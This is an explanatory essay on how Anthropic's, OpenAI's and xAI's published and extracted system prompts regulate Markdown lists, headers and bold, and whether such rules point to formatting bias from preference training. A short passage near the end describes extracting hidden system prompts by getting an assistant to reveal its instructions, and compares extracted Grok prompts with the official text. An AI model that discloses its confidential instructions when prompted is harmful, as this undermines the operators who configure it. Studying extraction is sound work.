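# System prompt rules on Markdown, lists and headers as evidence of formatting bias

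## What is a formatting rule in a system prompt, and what could it be evidence of?

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give them written instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation begins. Some of these instructions cover when the assistant should use bullet points, headers or bold type, and when it should write ordinary paragraphs. Anthropic, which develops Claude, included this one in the system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two models from autumn 2025: "Claude avoids over-formatting responses with elements like bold emphasis and headers."

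The rule would be mostly unnecessary if Claude already wrote in plain paragraphs, so Anthropic may have added it because Claude over-formats without it. Claude may over-format because its training rewarded formatted answers. This is plausible, since researchers have found that people and AI models often choose the more formatted of two answers. The rule may also reflect the company's taste, just as a newspaper can set rules for its headlines without studying how each reporter writes. The rule's wording is consistent with both explanations.

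### Markdown

A language model outputs a stream of text and has no separate control for type size or indentation. To produce a header or a list it writes in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which symbols such as # and * stand for layout. An answer about storing bread might leave the model like this:

```
### Storing bread

- **Counter:** two or three days, in a paper bag
- **Freezer:** up to three months, sliced first
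```

A chat app turns the number signs into a heading, the hyphens into bullets and the double asterisks into bold type, so the user sees roughly this:

> **Storing bread**
>
> - **Counter:** two or three days, in a paper bag
> - **Freezer:** up to three months, sliced first

The same facts fit into one sentence: "Bread keeps for two or three days on the counter in a paper bag, or up to three months in the freezer if you slice it first." Anyone who prefers the bulleted version is responding to the layout, since the content is the same.

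Software that cannot display Markdown shows the raw symbols, which gives operators a technical reason to write formatting rules. In the Sonnet 4.5 prompt, Anthropic asks for bullets in CommonMark, a standardised version of Markdown. That instruction helps bullets display correctly, but it isn't evidence of whether Claude uses too many of them. Some instructions ask for more formatting. *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic's introduction to its published prompts, gives "always providing code snippets in Markdown" as an example of behaviour the prompts encourage.

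### The system prompt, the app and the API

A system prompt is text that an assistant's operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The model processes it together with the user's message. It does not change the model itself, and its effect ends when the operator removes it. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat products in August 2024. The software developer Simon Willison reported this at the time and noted that some rules "clearly hint at annoying behavior" the company had tried to correct (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*).

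People use Claude mainly through Anthropic's app or its API (application programming interface). The app, a chat product for the web and phones, comes with Anthropic's system prompt. The API gives developers the model without that prompt, so they can write their own or use none. According to Anthropic's page for the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts, "These system prompt updates do not apply to the Anthropic API."

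Claude's answers can differ between the app, which has a system prompt, and the API, which can be used without one. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was. The reply included the names Claude and Anthropic but not the version, which the app's prompt supplies. Anthropic found a larger difference in testing. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anyone with API access can likewise see how the model writes without Anthropic's formatting rules.

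The published text is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, and the model described rules for using it that are not in the published prompt. A formatting rule missing from the published text could also be in a part that Anthropic does not publish.

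### How training could produce a taste for bullet points

The same trained model answers in the app and through the API, and it could acquire a preference for lists at several stages of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, available online as the RLHF Book, describes these stages in order.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model wrote George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a series of dated news items.

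Next, developers train the model on example answers, a stage called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. The RLHF Book describes this as the stage "where we teach formatting", where "formatting" mainly means the structure of a question followed by a reply. The model can also learn layout at this stage. It still learns token by token, so if the example answers are full of hyphens and double asterisks, it learns to produce those too.

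The next stage is preference training, in which labellers, or sometimes another AI model, compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model to score any answer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

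Lambert shows how preference training can change layout by comparing two versions of the open model Tülu 3 70B. The first was trained only on example answers, and the second was then also trained with DPO, a preference training method. Asked "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", the first version wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The second covered similar ground in three lists with thirteen items in total, each opening in bold, even though the developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length. This is a single question chosen to illustrate a point, so it shows that the change can happen but not how often.

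### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into scores. If answer A has the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. With equal scores each answer wins half the time, and as the gap grows the probability approaches one.

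Rankings of AI models often state the gap in Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. According to *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, the Elo method amounts to a step-by-step way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model. On the Elo scale, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), so a gap of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%, and a gap of 200 points means about 76%.

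According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, and the annotator's psychology and culture into one number. The score therefore doesn't show why an answer won. Suppose labellers chose the bulleted answer about bread over the plain sentence 64% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would give the bullets the equivalent of 100 Elo points, and reinforcement learning would push the assistant towards them just as it would towards a more accurate answer.

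### Bias in the judge, habit in the model

The bread example is a case of *formatting bias*, which is a judge's tendency to prefer a more formatted answer when its content is no better. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a general-purpose AI model asked to pick the better answer. The condition about content is needed because lists are often useful, and a judge can reasonably prefer a recipe with numbered steps.

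Measuring the bias is harder than defining it. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared how often features such as bold type and lists appear in the answers judges preferred and in those they rejected, and treated a significant difference as a "potential bias pattern". The qualifier "potential" is warranted because answers with more lists may also be longer or more complete.

A *formatting habit* is the answering model's tendency to use lists, headers or bold when nothing in the prompt asks for them.

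A biased judge and a model that overuses formatting can each exist without the other. A company may use a biased AI judge only to rank finished models, so the bias never reaches training, or it may correct for the bias first. A model can also pick up the habit from example answers written by people fond of bullet points. Even fair judges could produce it. If most of their comparisons concerned how-to questions, they would rightly prefer lists, and the model might then use lists in a conversation about a bereavement.

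### Corrective rules and house-style rules

A *corrective rule* counteracts something the model does by default. Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something foolish. He took Anthropic's instruction against lists in "chit chat" as an indication that language models tend to answer with lists.

Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher who has worked on Claude's system prompts, described one such correction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Claude had picked up a habit in training of opening its replies with "Certainly". Anthropic banned the word in the system prompt, later improved the training, and then dropped the rule. Askell called the system prompt a "less robust but faster" way of solving problems. She also explained that an instruction never to do something may be meant to reduce a behaviour from 20 or 30 percent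 of replies to a couple of percent. A flat ban on bullet points may therefore overstate how strongly its author objects to them.

In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (2025), Drew Breunig, who writes about AI products, calls rules of this sort "hot-fixes". Breunig saw that several had disappeared between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and concluded that training had almost certainly made them unnecessary. Willison's tests of Claude Sonnet 4 only partly support this. The model counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly without the old instruction to count step by step. But in both the app and the API, it still failed a modified riddle of the kind that another deleted instruction had addressed, and restoring that instruction did not help much. So Anthropic may delete a rule even though the problem remains.

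Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers, says that earlier models overused bullets and bold in chat and that many prompts contain rules to reduce this. Fable 5.1 tends the other way, so the guide advises developers to remove or replace such rules. It gives no figures and does not identify which rules in Anthropic's own app had this purpose.

A *house-style rule* states how a product should sound or look, whatever the model does by default. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because formatting makes a conversation more formal and professional. That reason would apply even to a model that rarely used lists. The current rule in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is that Claude uses lists when someone asks for them or when complex content makes them helpful,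 which can also be read as a house-style rule.

The same rule can express a preference and correct a model's habit. Anthropic might want plain prose in emotional conversations and also have a model that keeps using bullets in them. Askell's account of system prompts covers both purposes, patching issues and adjusting behaviour to people's preferences. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, likewise treats prompts as responses to models' quirks and to product design. He also complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed curt points into dense paragraphs, and he blames this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without saying why. If he is right, a rule can remove the bullets while the writing still reads like a list.

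### What has to be true for a rule to count as evidence

A rule against heavy formatting is evidence of formatting bias only if four things hold:

1. Judges favour formatted answers when the content is equal or worse.
2. Preference training passes that bias on to the model.
3. The model over-formats when no system prompt restrains it.
4. The company wrote the rule for that reason.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test judges by showing them the same content in two layouts, and can look for the effect of preference training by comparing a model before and after. They can use the API to see how a model writes without the app's prompt. For the most part, only the people who wrote a company's rule know why they wrote it.

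A formatting rule alone is stronger evidence that a model over-formats if companies rarely write such rules just for style. In an invented example, a company would write the rule with 90% probability if its model over-formatted, and with 60% probability if it did not, because it likes plain prose. A reader who thought over-formatting was 50% likely before seeing the rule should then raise that estimate to 60%. If the company would write the rule only 10% of the time without the problem, the reader should raise it to 90%. Even if the model does over-format, it may have learned to do so from its example answers, with no biased judge involved.

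## What have Claude's published prompts said about lists, headers and bold since 2024?

Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for Claude's app, and the archive goes back to July 2024, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). In November 2024, Anthropic told Claude how far to indent a nested bullet and not to use bullets unless the user asked for a list. By September 2026, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 allowed lists wherever they made complex content clearer.

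Each model has its own prompt, so several sets of rules apply at the same time. Anthropic prints new wording in bold but doesn't mark deletions, so readers can find a dropped rule only by comparing two versions. Willison keeps copies of the prompts in a repository that shows the words added and removed. Even so, a formatting change is easy to miss. Willison has another AI model pick out the most interesting changes in each new prompt, and its five points on Fable 5.1 leave out the list rules, which Anthropic had largely rewritten.

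The rules fall into five kinds. Display rules make Markdown appear correctly, restrictions limit how much of it Claude uses, and tone rules call for plain prose in particular situations. Permissions allow lists in certain cases. Request rules cover what Claude does when the user asks for more or less formatting. A sentence can belong to more than one kind, as when Anthropic bans lists "unless" the user wants one.

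| Date of prompt | Model | New or changed formatting rules | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | "Claude uses markdown for code"; good practice in Markdown generally | Display |
| 22 November 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | Exact spacing and indents; no lists unless the user asks: "its prose should never include bullets or numbered lists anywhere" | Display, restriction, request |
| February 2025 (model's release) | Sonnet 3.7 | "Claude avoids writing lists"; none in casual, empathetic or advice-driven conversations | Restriction, tone |
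| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 | Reports, documents and explanations "never include bullets, numbered lists, or excessive bolded text anywhere" | Restriction |
| 31 July 2025 | Opus 4 | Bullets in "CommonMark standard markdown" | Display |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | "The minimum formatting appropriate to make the response clear and readable"; lists in casual talk if the user asks | Restriction, request |
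| 19 November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Lists on request, or when "essential to clearly express the information"; Claude always obeys requests for no formatting; no bullets in refusals | Permission, request, tone |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Blank lines before lists and after headers, "required for correct rendering" | Display |
| 18 January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Blank-line rule disappears | Display |
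| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | Shorter wording; prose in reports "unless the person asks for a list or ranking"; clause on requests for no formatting disappears | Restriction, request |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Lists on request or when "they help with clarity"; ban for reports disappears; no formatting in personal chats; clause on requests for no formatting returns | Permission, restriction, tone, request |

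Several other prompts repeat the wording of an earlier one. Opus 4.1 has the same rules as Opus 4, and Haiku 4.5's first prompt, from October 2025, has the same rules as Sonnet 4.5's. The prompts for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, dated February to April 2026, repeat the list rules from Opus 4.5's January prompt word for word.

### Rules for correct display

Some of Anthropic's rules are only about typing. The Sonnet 3.5 prompt of October 2024 has a general instruction to follow good practice in Markdown, and the November version spells that practice out. Claude puts one space after the hash sign of a header, leaves a blank line before and after headers, lists and blocks of code, and indents a nested bullet by two spaces:

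```
- Storing bread
  - Counter: two or three days
  - Freezer: up to three months
```

Without the indents, a chat app would show all three bullets at the same level. In November 2024 these rules rarely applied, because the same prompt allowed lists only when the user asked for them.

Anthropic kept revising its rules for displaying lists. In May 2025 the Opus 4 prompt required Markdown for bullets. In July the requirement became CommonMark, the standardised version of Markdown. The Opus 4.5 prompt of 24 November 2025 added a paragraph on blank lines, which Anthropic deleted less than two months later, in January 2026. The Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts from the day of the deletion still mention CommonMark. The list rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't mention spacing or a Markdown standard.

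Anthropic also removed the sentence on Markdown for code, which is in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt but not in the Opus 4 prompt of May 2025 or later ones. Anthropic's introduction to its prompts gave code snippets as an example until at least April 2026. In a later version, the example is instead discussing topics factually and objectively.

### Restrictions

The November 2024 ban on bulleted and numbered lists was the broadest. It applied to every kind of answer unless the user explicitly asked for a list. Anthropic told Claude to write lists within ordinary sentences instead, with commas between the items. If Claude did use bullets, each had to be at least one or two sentences long unless the user wanted something else, so "Freezer: up to three months" was too short. The ban did not cover headers or bold.

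With Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic changed "never" to "avoids" in its rule on lists. If Claude did need a list, it was to focus on the key information rather than try to be comprehensive. Under the surrounding instructions, Claude was to give the shortest answer it could, in one to three sentences or a short paragraph where that was enough, so the list rule limited length as well as layout.

The word "never" came back in the Opus 4 prompt of May 2025, this time to ban lists in reports, documents, technical documentation and explanations. The prompt also told Claude to avoid excessive bold. The scope of the ban is hard to tell because the sentence is ungrammatical. It bans lists in those kinds of writing "or unless" the user explicitly asks for one, and something seems to be missing before "unless". Anthropic may have meant to ban lists everywhere except on request, as in 2024, with reports as the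 main example, or to ban them only in the kinds of writing it named, which would let Claude put a recipe in numbered steps. The faulty sentence was still in the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it only in Fable 5, where the exception clearly applies to the ban for reports.

Even on the narrower reading, the ban covered a lot. "Explanations" could include most answers to a question beginning with "how" or "why".

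Anthropic began discouraging headers in September 2025, with a rule against over-formatting in the Sonnet 4.5 prompt. It also told Claude to use only as much formatting as a clear and readable answer needs, which is a matter of degree, unlike the ban for reports that stayed in the same prompt. Anthropic extended an older sentence about casual conversation to cover questions and answers, telling Claude to avoid headers, Markdown and lists in both unless the user asked for a list. In November it added lists and bullet points to the sentence on over-formatting, which then named all the main elements of Markdown layout.

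From then until Fable 5, Claude's prompts limited formatting in general, banned lists outright in certain documents and set a minimum length for bullets. Askell explained that Anthropic may write "never" when it only hopes to make a behaviour rare, so the strong wording doesn't show how strictly the company expected Claude to comply.

### Tone rules

In the Sonnet 3.7 prompt, Anthropic also tied formatting to the mood of a conversation. It told Claude to sound natural and warm, write in sentences or paragraphs, and avoid lists in casual, emotional, empathetic or advice-driven conversations. The rule had no exception. Read literally, it required Claude to answer in prose even if someone chatting about a new puppy asked for a list of ten names. Anthropic kept the rule in the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 prompts, and in September 2025 added an exception for users who ask for a list.

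Under the November 2025 prompts, Claude writes prose in "typical" conversations and in reply to simple questions, and the earlier references to emotional, empathetic and advice-driven talk are gone. The new rule is broader in one respect, because it covers typical conversations that aren't emotional and simple factual questions asked outside a conversation. It may also be narrower, because someone who wants advice on a complicated choice between two mortgages isn't asking a simple question, but would have received prose under the older rule.

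In the same prompts, Anthropic introduced a rule that Claude never uses bullet points when it has decided not to help with a task, because the extra care can "soften the blow". This rule outlasted most of the others and appears in the prompts for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Permissions and requests

For a long time Anthropic wrote much more about when Claude should not use lists than about when it could. The Opus 4 prompt of May 2025 allowed Markdown and lists for tasks other than casual conversation. But Anthropic had already ruled out lists in reports, documentation and explanations, and it did not name the tasks where Claude could still use them.

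The permission became more exact on 19 November 2025, in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Claude should generally use lists and other formatting only if one of two conditions holds:

- The person asks for it.
- The response has many sides to it, and lists are essential to express the information clearly.

The second condition is demanding, because a complicated answer can still work well in prose. It also conflicts with the ban on bullets in reports and explanations. Suppose a user wants an explanation of how five types of visa differ in cost, length of stay and right to work. The answer has many sides, and a list might well be essential, but Claude's explanations should contain no bullets unless the user asks for them. The prompt doesn't rank one rule above the other. The word "generally" softens the conditions and could mean the ban takes precedence, but Claude would have to infer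 that.

Since 2024, Claude's prompts had made an exception to their limits on lists when a user asked for one. The November 2025 prompts added that Claude should always comply if someone explicitly asks for minimal formatting, or for no bullets, headers, lists or bold. This rule has no exceptions, so it would apply to a technical manual as much as to a chat. It comes last among the list rules in the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts. Five days later, in the Opus 4.5 prompt, Anthropic moved it up to second, directly after the sentence on over-formatting.

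### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The list rules in the Claude Fable 5 prompt, dated 9 June 2026, run to about 160 words, down from about 265 in the Opus 4.7 prompt from April. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page, gives the newer prompt in English. Anthropic also condensed other parts of the prompt, including those on politics and on Claude's own mistakes. Most of the list rules kept their meaning. Claude should still avoid over-formatting, use lists only under the two conditions, write reports in prose and never put bullets in a refusal. The main omission is the clause on requests for no formatting.

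In the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September 2026, Anthropic cut the list rules to about 115 words and changed what several of them require. The rules now begin by allowing lists when someone asks for them or when the content is complex enough that lists help. The Fable 5 prompt allowed lists "only" when someone asked or when they were "essential for clarity".

The difference matters for the many answers where a list would help but isn't essential. Suppose someone asks how three phone plans compare on price, data and contract length. A few sentences could hold all nine facts, but a list would make them easier to compare. Fable 5's wording calls for sentences here, while Fable 5.1's allows a list. The new prompt is not entirely consistent, because its next line still limits Claude to the minimum formatting needed for clarity, and a strict reader of that line would still write sentences.

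Fable 5.1's prompt no longer includes the ban for reports, documents, technical documentation and explanations, the minimum length for bullets, or the example sentence that showed Claude how to write a list with commas. It also drops the instruction to avoid over-formatting, which contained the only restriction that mentioned headers by name. Its list rules now mention headers and bold only in the clause about users who don't want them. If someone asks for an installation guide, Claude can now use numbered steps under short headers, provided they make the guide clearer.

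For personal conversations, by contrast, the wording became stricter. Under Fable 5's prompt, Claude uses prose instead of lists in typical conversation and for simple questions, unless the user wants a list. Under Fable 5.1's, Claude uses no formatting, including bold and headers, in friendly, personal or emotional chats. The new sentence has no exception for requests, although the general permission to use lists on request may still apply. The new rule covers fewer conversations, because a simple factual question is neither personal nor emotional. Anthropic moved the phrase about typical conversation and simple questions to a paragraph on length, where it now means only that such answers can be short.

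In that paragraph, Anthropic also tells Claude to weigh a dense, comprehensive answer against the reader's need to scan it quickly and find the most important part. Headers and bullets are common ways of making text easy to scan, though Anthropic doesn't mention them there. Fable 5's instructions on tone and formatting include no equivalent instruction.

Comparing only these two prompts can make an old rule look new. In Breunig's side-by-side comparison of their list rules, the clause on requests for no formatting appears only in the newer prompt, but Anthropic had used the same sentence in the Opus 4.7 prompt five months earlier. The ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was in the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 prompts of February 2026, disappeared with Opus 4.7, and returned in Fable 5.1 with an explanation. The permission for lists may also predate Fable 5.1, since Claude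 Opus 5, which Anthropic released between the two Fable models, has much the same rule in its prompt.

Breunig worked from an unofficial copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt that includes web search instructions missing from the published version. The list rules are the same in both, so if the unofficial copy is genuine, they also apply in chats where Claude can search the web.

One example in the Fable 5.1 prompt is hard to square with the prompt's rule on refusals. To show how Claude should handle copyright, Anthropic included a sample answer to a user who wants a close copy of the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Claude declines and offers two alternatives in a numbered list. A later rule forbids bullet points in refusals but doesn't mention numbered lists, so the example technically complies. It hardly serves the rule's purpose, though, since a numbered list makes a refusal look no softer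 than a bulleted one.

The stricter rules also remained in use elsewhere in the app. On 2 September 2026, Willison found that the newest prompt for Haiku 4.5 was still the one from 18 January, which bans lists in reports. According to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt, Haiku 4.5 is among the company's most recent models, and people can switch models mid-conversation. A user who asked both models for the same report could therefore get two different layouts that both follow Anthropic's instructions.

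### The reasons Anthropic states

Anthropic rarely explained its formatting rules in the prompts. It gave no reason for the ban of November 2024, or for the ban for reports in any version from Opus 4 to Fable 5. The rules on casual conversation in Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 contain a partial explanation, because they mention prose together with a natural, warm and empathetic tone. In September 2025, the Sonnet 4.5 prompt introduced clarity as a measure of how much formatting is enough. That doesn't explain why a report should have no bullets, since a bulleted report can be clear.

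Two months later Anthropic gave explicit reasons for two narrower rules. Lists and headers needed blank lines to display correctly, and refusals were to be in prose because that made them easier to take. In Fable 5.1 Anthropic also explained that it wanted plain prose in personal chats because formatting sounds too formal there. Breunig complained that the earlier prompt gave no reason for discouraging bullets. He is right about reports and ordinary conversation, but Fable 5 did include a reason for keeping bullets out of refusals.

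All these reasons concern the reader or the screen. No version in the table says that Claude uses too many lists without instructions. The closest is the word "over-formatting", which Anthropic used from September 2025 until Fable 5. Anthropic did admit other weaknesses in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt of November 2024, which has the broadest ban on lists. That prompt says that Claude sometimes overlooks small changes to well-known puzzles, and that it can count words and letters accurately only if it numbers them one by one.

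## Do other companies' prompts restrain formatting or ask for it?

OpenAI now offers developers a ready-made instruction for making its models write in plain paragraphs, with wording similar to Anthropic's rules for Claude. A year earlier, OpenAI's general guidelines made Markdown the default and set no limit on how much a model should use.

OpenAI and Google do not publish the system prompts for ChatGPT and Gemini. xAI has posted prompts for its assistant, Grok, since May 2025, so Willison overstated slightly in April 2026 when he called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. OpenAI does publish text about layout in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and in its guides for developers who write their own prompts.

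### OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025

The Model Spec covers both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, whereas a system prompt is added after training. A formatting rule in the Spec therefore describes a habit OpenAI wants training to produce, and is harder to read as a patch for something that went wrong in training.

In early 2025, OpenAI treated bullet points as acceptable formatting. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's post on the February version, includes default formatting guidance in a section called "Use appropriate style." The stated goal is clarity, and the examples of suitable delivery include "neat bullet points," short pieces of code, and voice conversations.

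The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a guideline headed "Use Markdown with LaTeX extensions" (LaTeX is a notation for mathematics). Unless someone specifies otherwise, the model writes in Markdown and can use headings, bold, italics, tables and code. The detailed instructions are about correct display, such as naming the programming language at the top of a code block and putting a backslash before a symbol that should appear as itself. The only example is a one-line answer giving the derivative of x².

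This guideline is a display rule. It doesn't cover how many headers an answer should have or when a paragraph would work better, so an answer in three plain paragraphs complies, and so does one with five headers and a table.

It is also a weak rule. OpenAI ranks the Spec's instructions by authority, and a "guideline" ranks lowest. Users can override one implicitly, through context or past conversations. Developers can override one too, and OpenAI had already done so for the API. Its guide to GPT-5, quoted in the developer forum post *FYI*, gave answers without Markdown as the default because some software can't display Markdown.

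The approved sample answers in the Spec give a better idea of the layout OpenAI had in mind. A user who complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late gets a short paragraph, as does one who dreads Monday. A user who asks for every week between November 2023 and May 2024 gets a numbered list. Anthropic's rules would lead to much the same answers, but OpenAI didn't comment on the layout of any of the three. It chose the first two to illustrate warmth and the third to show that the model should take on tedious work.

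### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and that style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. A German report, Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), traces the same change to the Spec's changelog.

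However, OpenAI's idea of "style" went well beyond layout. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions, found that whole sections on loving humanity and being curious had been removed, and objected that these were never just matters of style. The cut is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about bullets or headers specifically. Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions Markdown, and the old default could have survived among the remaining rules.

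A model can easily adapt to the preferences of a user it knows. The new Spec has a section on using past conversations and memories, so a user who asked for no bullets last week might not have to ask again. With a new user, the model has to rely on what training has taught it about people's preferences in general, including any bias towards heavy formatting. A written rule in favour of plain prose would work against that bias. Constantin reports that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so even an exact formatting rule would not show how ChatGPT writes.

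### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's guides for developers are more specific about lists. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* is undated, but the model was in use by 28 April 2026, when Willison posted about OpenAI's instructions for it in Codex, a coding tool. The guide has a section on formatting with a sample prompt for "plain conversational formatting". Under this prompt, the model writes normal conversation, explanations, reports and documentation in plain paragraphs. It uses headers, bold text and lists "sparingly", in these cases:

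- The user asks for them.
- The answer needs a clear comparison or ranking.
- The information would be harder to scan as prose.

The third condition is easier to meet than Anthropic's rule at the time, which allowed lists only when they were essential for clarity. OpenAI's sample also allows a list that only makes the answer easier to scan. OpenAI is slightly less firm than Anthropic about requests for less formatting. The model should honour them "unless there is a strong reason not to", whereas Claude's prompts, when they cover such requests, make no exception.

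Developers can copy the sample if it suits their product, and OpenAI describes all such samples as starting points. In the same guide, OpenAI tells developers who want more structure that they can specify the number of sections or the width of tables, and can use heavier structure where it helps the reader or where their software needs a fixed layout. But in the only general-purpose formatting prompt it wrote out in full, OpenAI asks for less structure.

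According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 is concise and direct by default and easy to steer on format, and developers of conversational products may need to specify the warmth and formatting they want. OpenAI doesn't present its formatting guidance as a cure for over-formatting, and its reasoning is closer to that behind a house style.

The guide may also help explain why the newer formatting rules are milder than the old ones. OpenAI advises developers to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules, and to give the model criteria for anything that takes judgement. Older prompts relied on absolute words to control the model, but GPT-5.5 follows instructions literally and thoroughly. OpenAI now discourages sentences like Anthropic's 2025 rule that reports should "never include bullets". A company whose opinion of bullets hasn't changed could still move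 from "never" to "sparingly" because its newer models follow instructions more closely.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the guide to the next model, gives no specific advice on lists or headers, but it recommends shorter prompts in general. In some of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI warns that results will vary, and coding tests don't show how shorter prompts affect the layout of a chat. But the results give companies a reason, unrelated to formatting, to delete formatting rules.

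The GPT-5.6 guide also advises keeping only those style instructions that "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap". These two purposes are nearly the same as those of a house-style rule and a corrective rule. Because the gap must be "measured", a developer who wanted to keep a rule against bullets as a correction would first have to count how often the model used bullets without it. OpenAI published no such count with its own sample for GPT-5.5.

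OpenAI's advice on lists returned with GPT-6 Astra. By September 2026, the Japanese site TechFeed was reporting that OpenAI recommended prose with one main idea per paragraph, rather than relying on lists or Markdown decoration. According to the report, the model should use lists for information that is parallel, sequential or easier to compare that way, and avoid nested lists unless prose can't express the hierarchy. Because this is a secondary report, its exact wording deserves less weight than that of the GPT-5.5 sample, but both advise restraint in formatting.

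OpenAI meanwhile urged developers to prescribe less. Eric Provencher, who works on developer experience there, said in October that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026). Southern's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI suggested developers revisit any instruction to "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default.

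Some of OpenAI's sample prompts seem to be corrections. The Chinese news site Sina Tech translated eight of them from the GPT-6.2 guides in *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026). It introduced them as fixes for writing that is hard to follow, work abandoned halfway and designs that all look alike. Writing can be hard to follow because it is chopped into fragments or packed into dense paragraphs, so the complaint isn't by itself evidence of too many bullets.

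### Grok and the trouble with extracted prompts

When a company keeps its prompt private, people sometimes extract it by getting the assistant to reveal its instructions. The model generates the extracted text and may shorten, reword or invent parts of it. Three extracted copies of Grok 3's prompt date from the weeks before xAI released the official one, so comparing them with the official version gives a rough check of their accuracy.

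xAI began publishing after an "unauthorized" change to the prompt led Grok to bring up white genocide unprompted in replies on X, according to the news report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The official text appeared in mid-May 2025 and was reposted with a Chinese translation in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025). It opens by naming the model and then lists its tools, starting with the ability to analyse profiles and posts on X.

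Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), a copy extracted on 4 May, opens almost identically. xAI had not yet released its text, so whoever posted this copy could not have taken it from the release, and the extraction was therefore largely faithful, at least at the start. The copy in phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]* differs in small ways, such as an added comma and "users" for "user", and has a line about memory that is missing from the same place in the May copy.

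Both copies could still be accurate. xAI's official file is a template that includes the lines on web search and memory only when those features are switched on, so two users can receive different prompts on the same day. An extraction captures one of these prompts, and a rule missing from it might apply to another user.

The earliest copy, from 23 April and also titled *Grok 3 System Prompt* (Leaked System Prompts, 2025), is the least faithful. It changes "built by xAI" to "created by xAI", reduces full sentences to notes, and puts the whole text under headings such as "General Instructions". The substance is similar, but this copy looks like a summary of the prompt, laid out as an outline.

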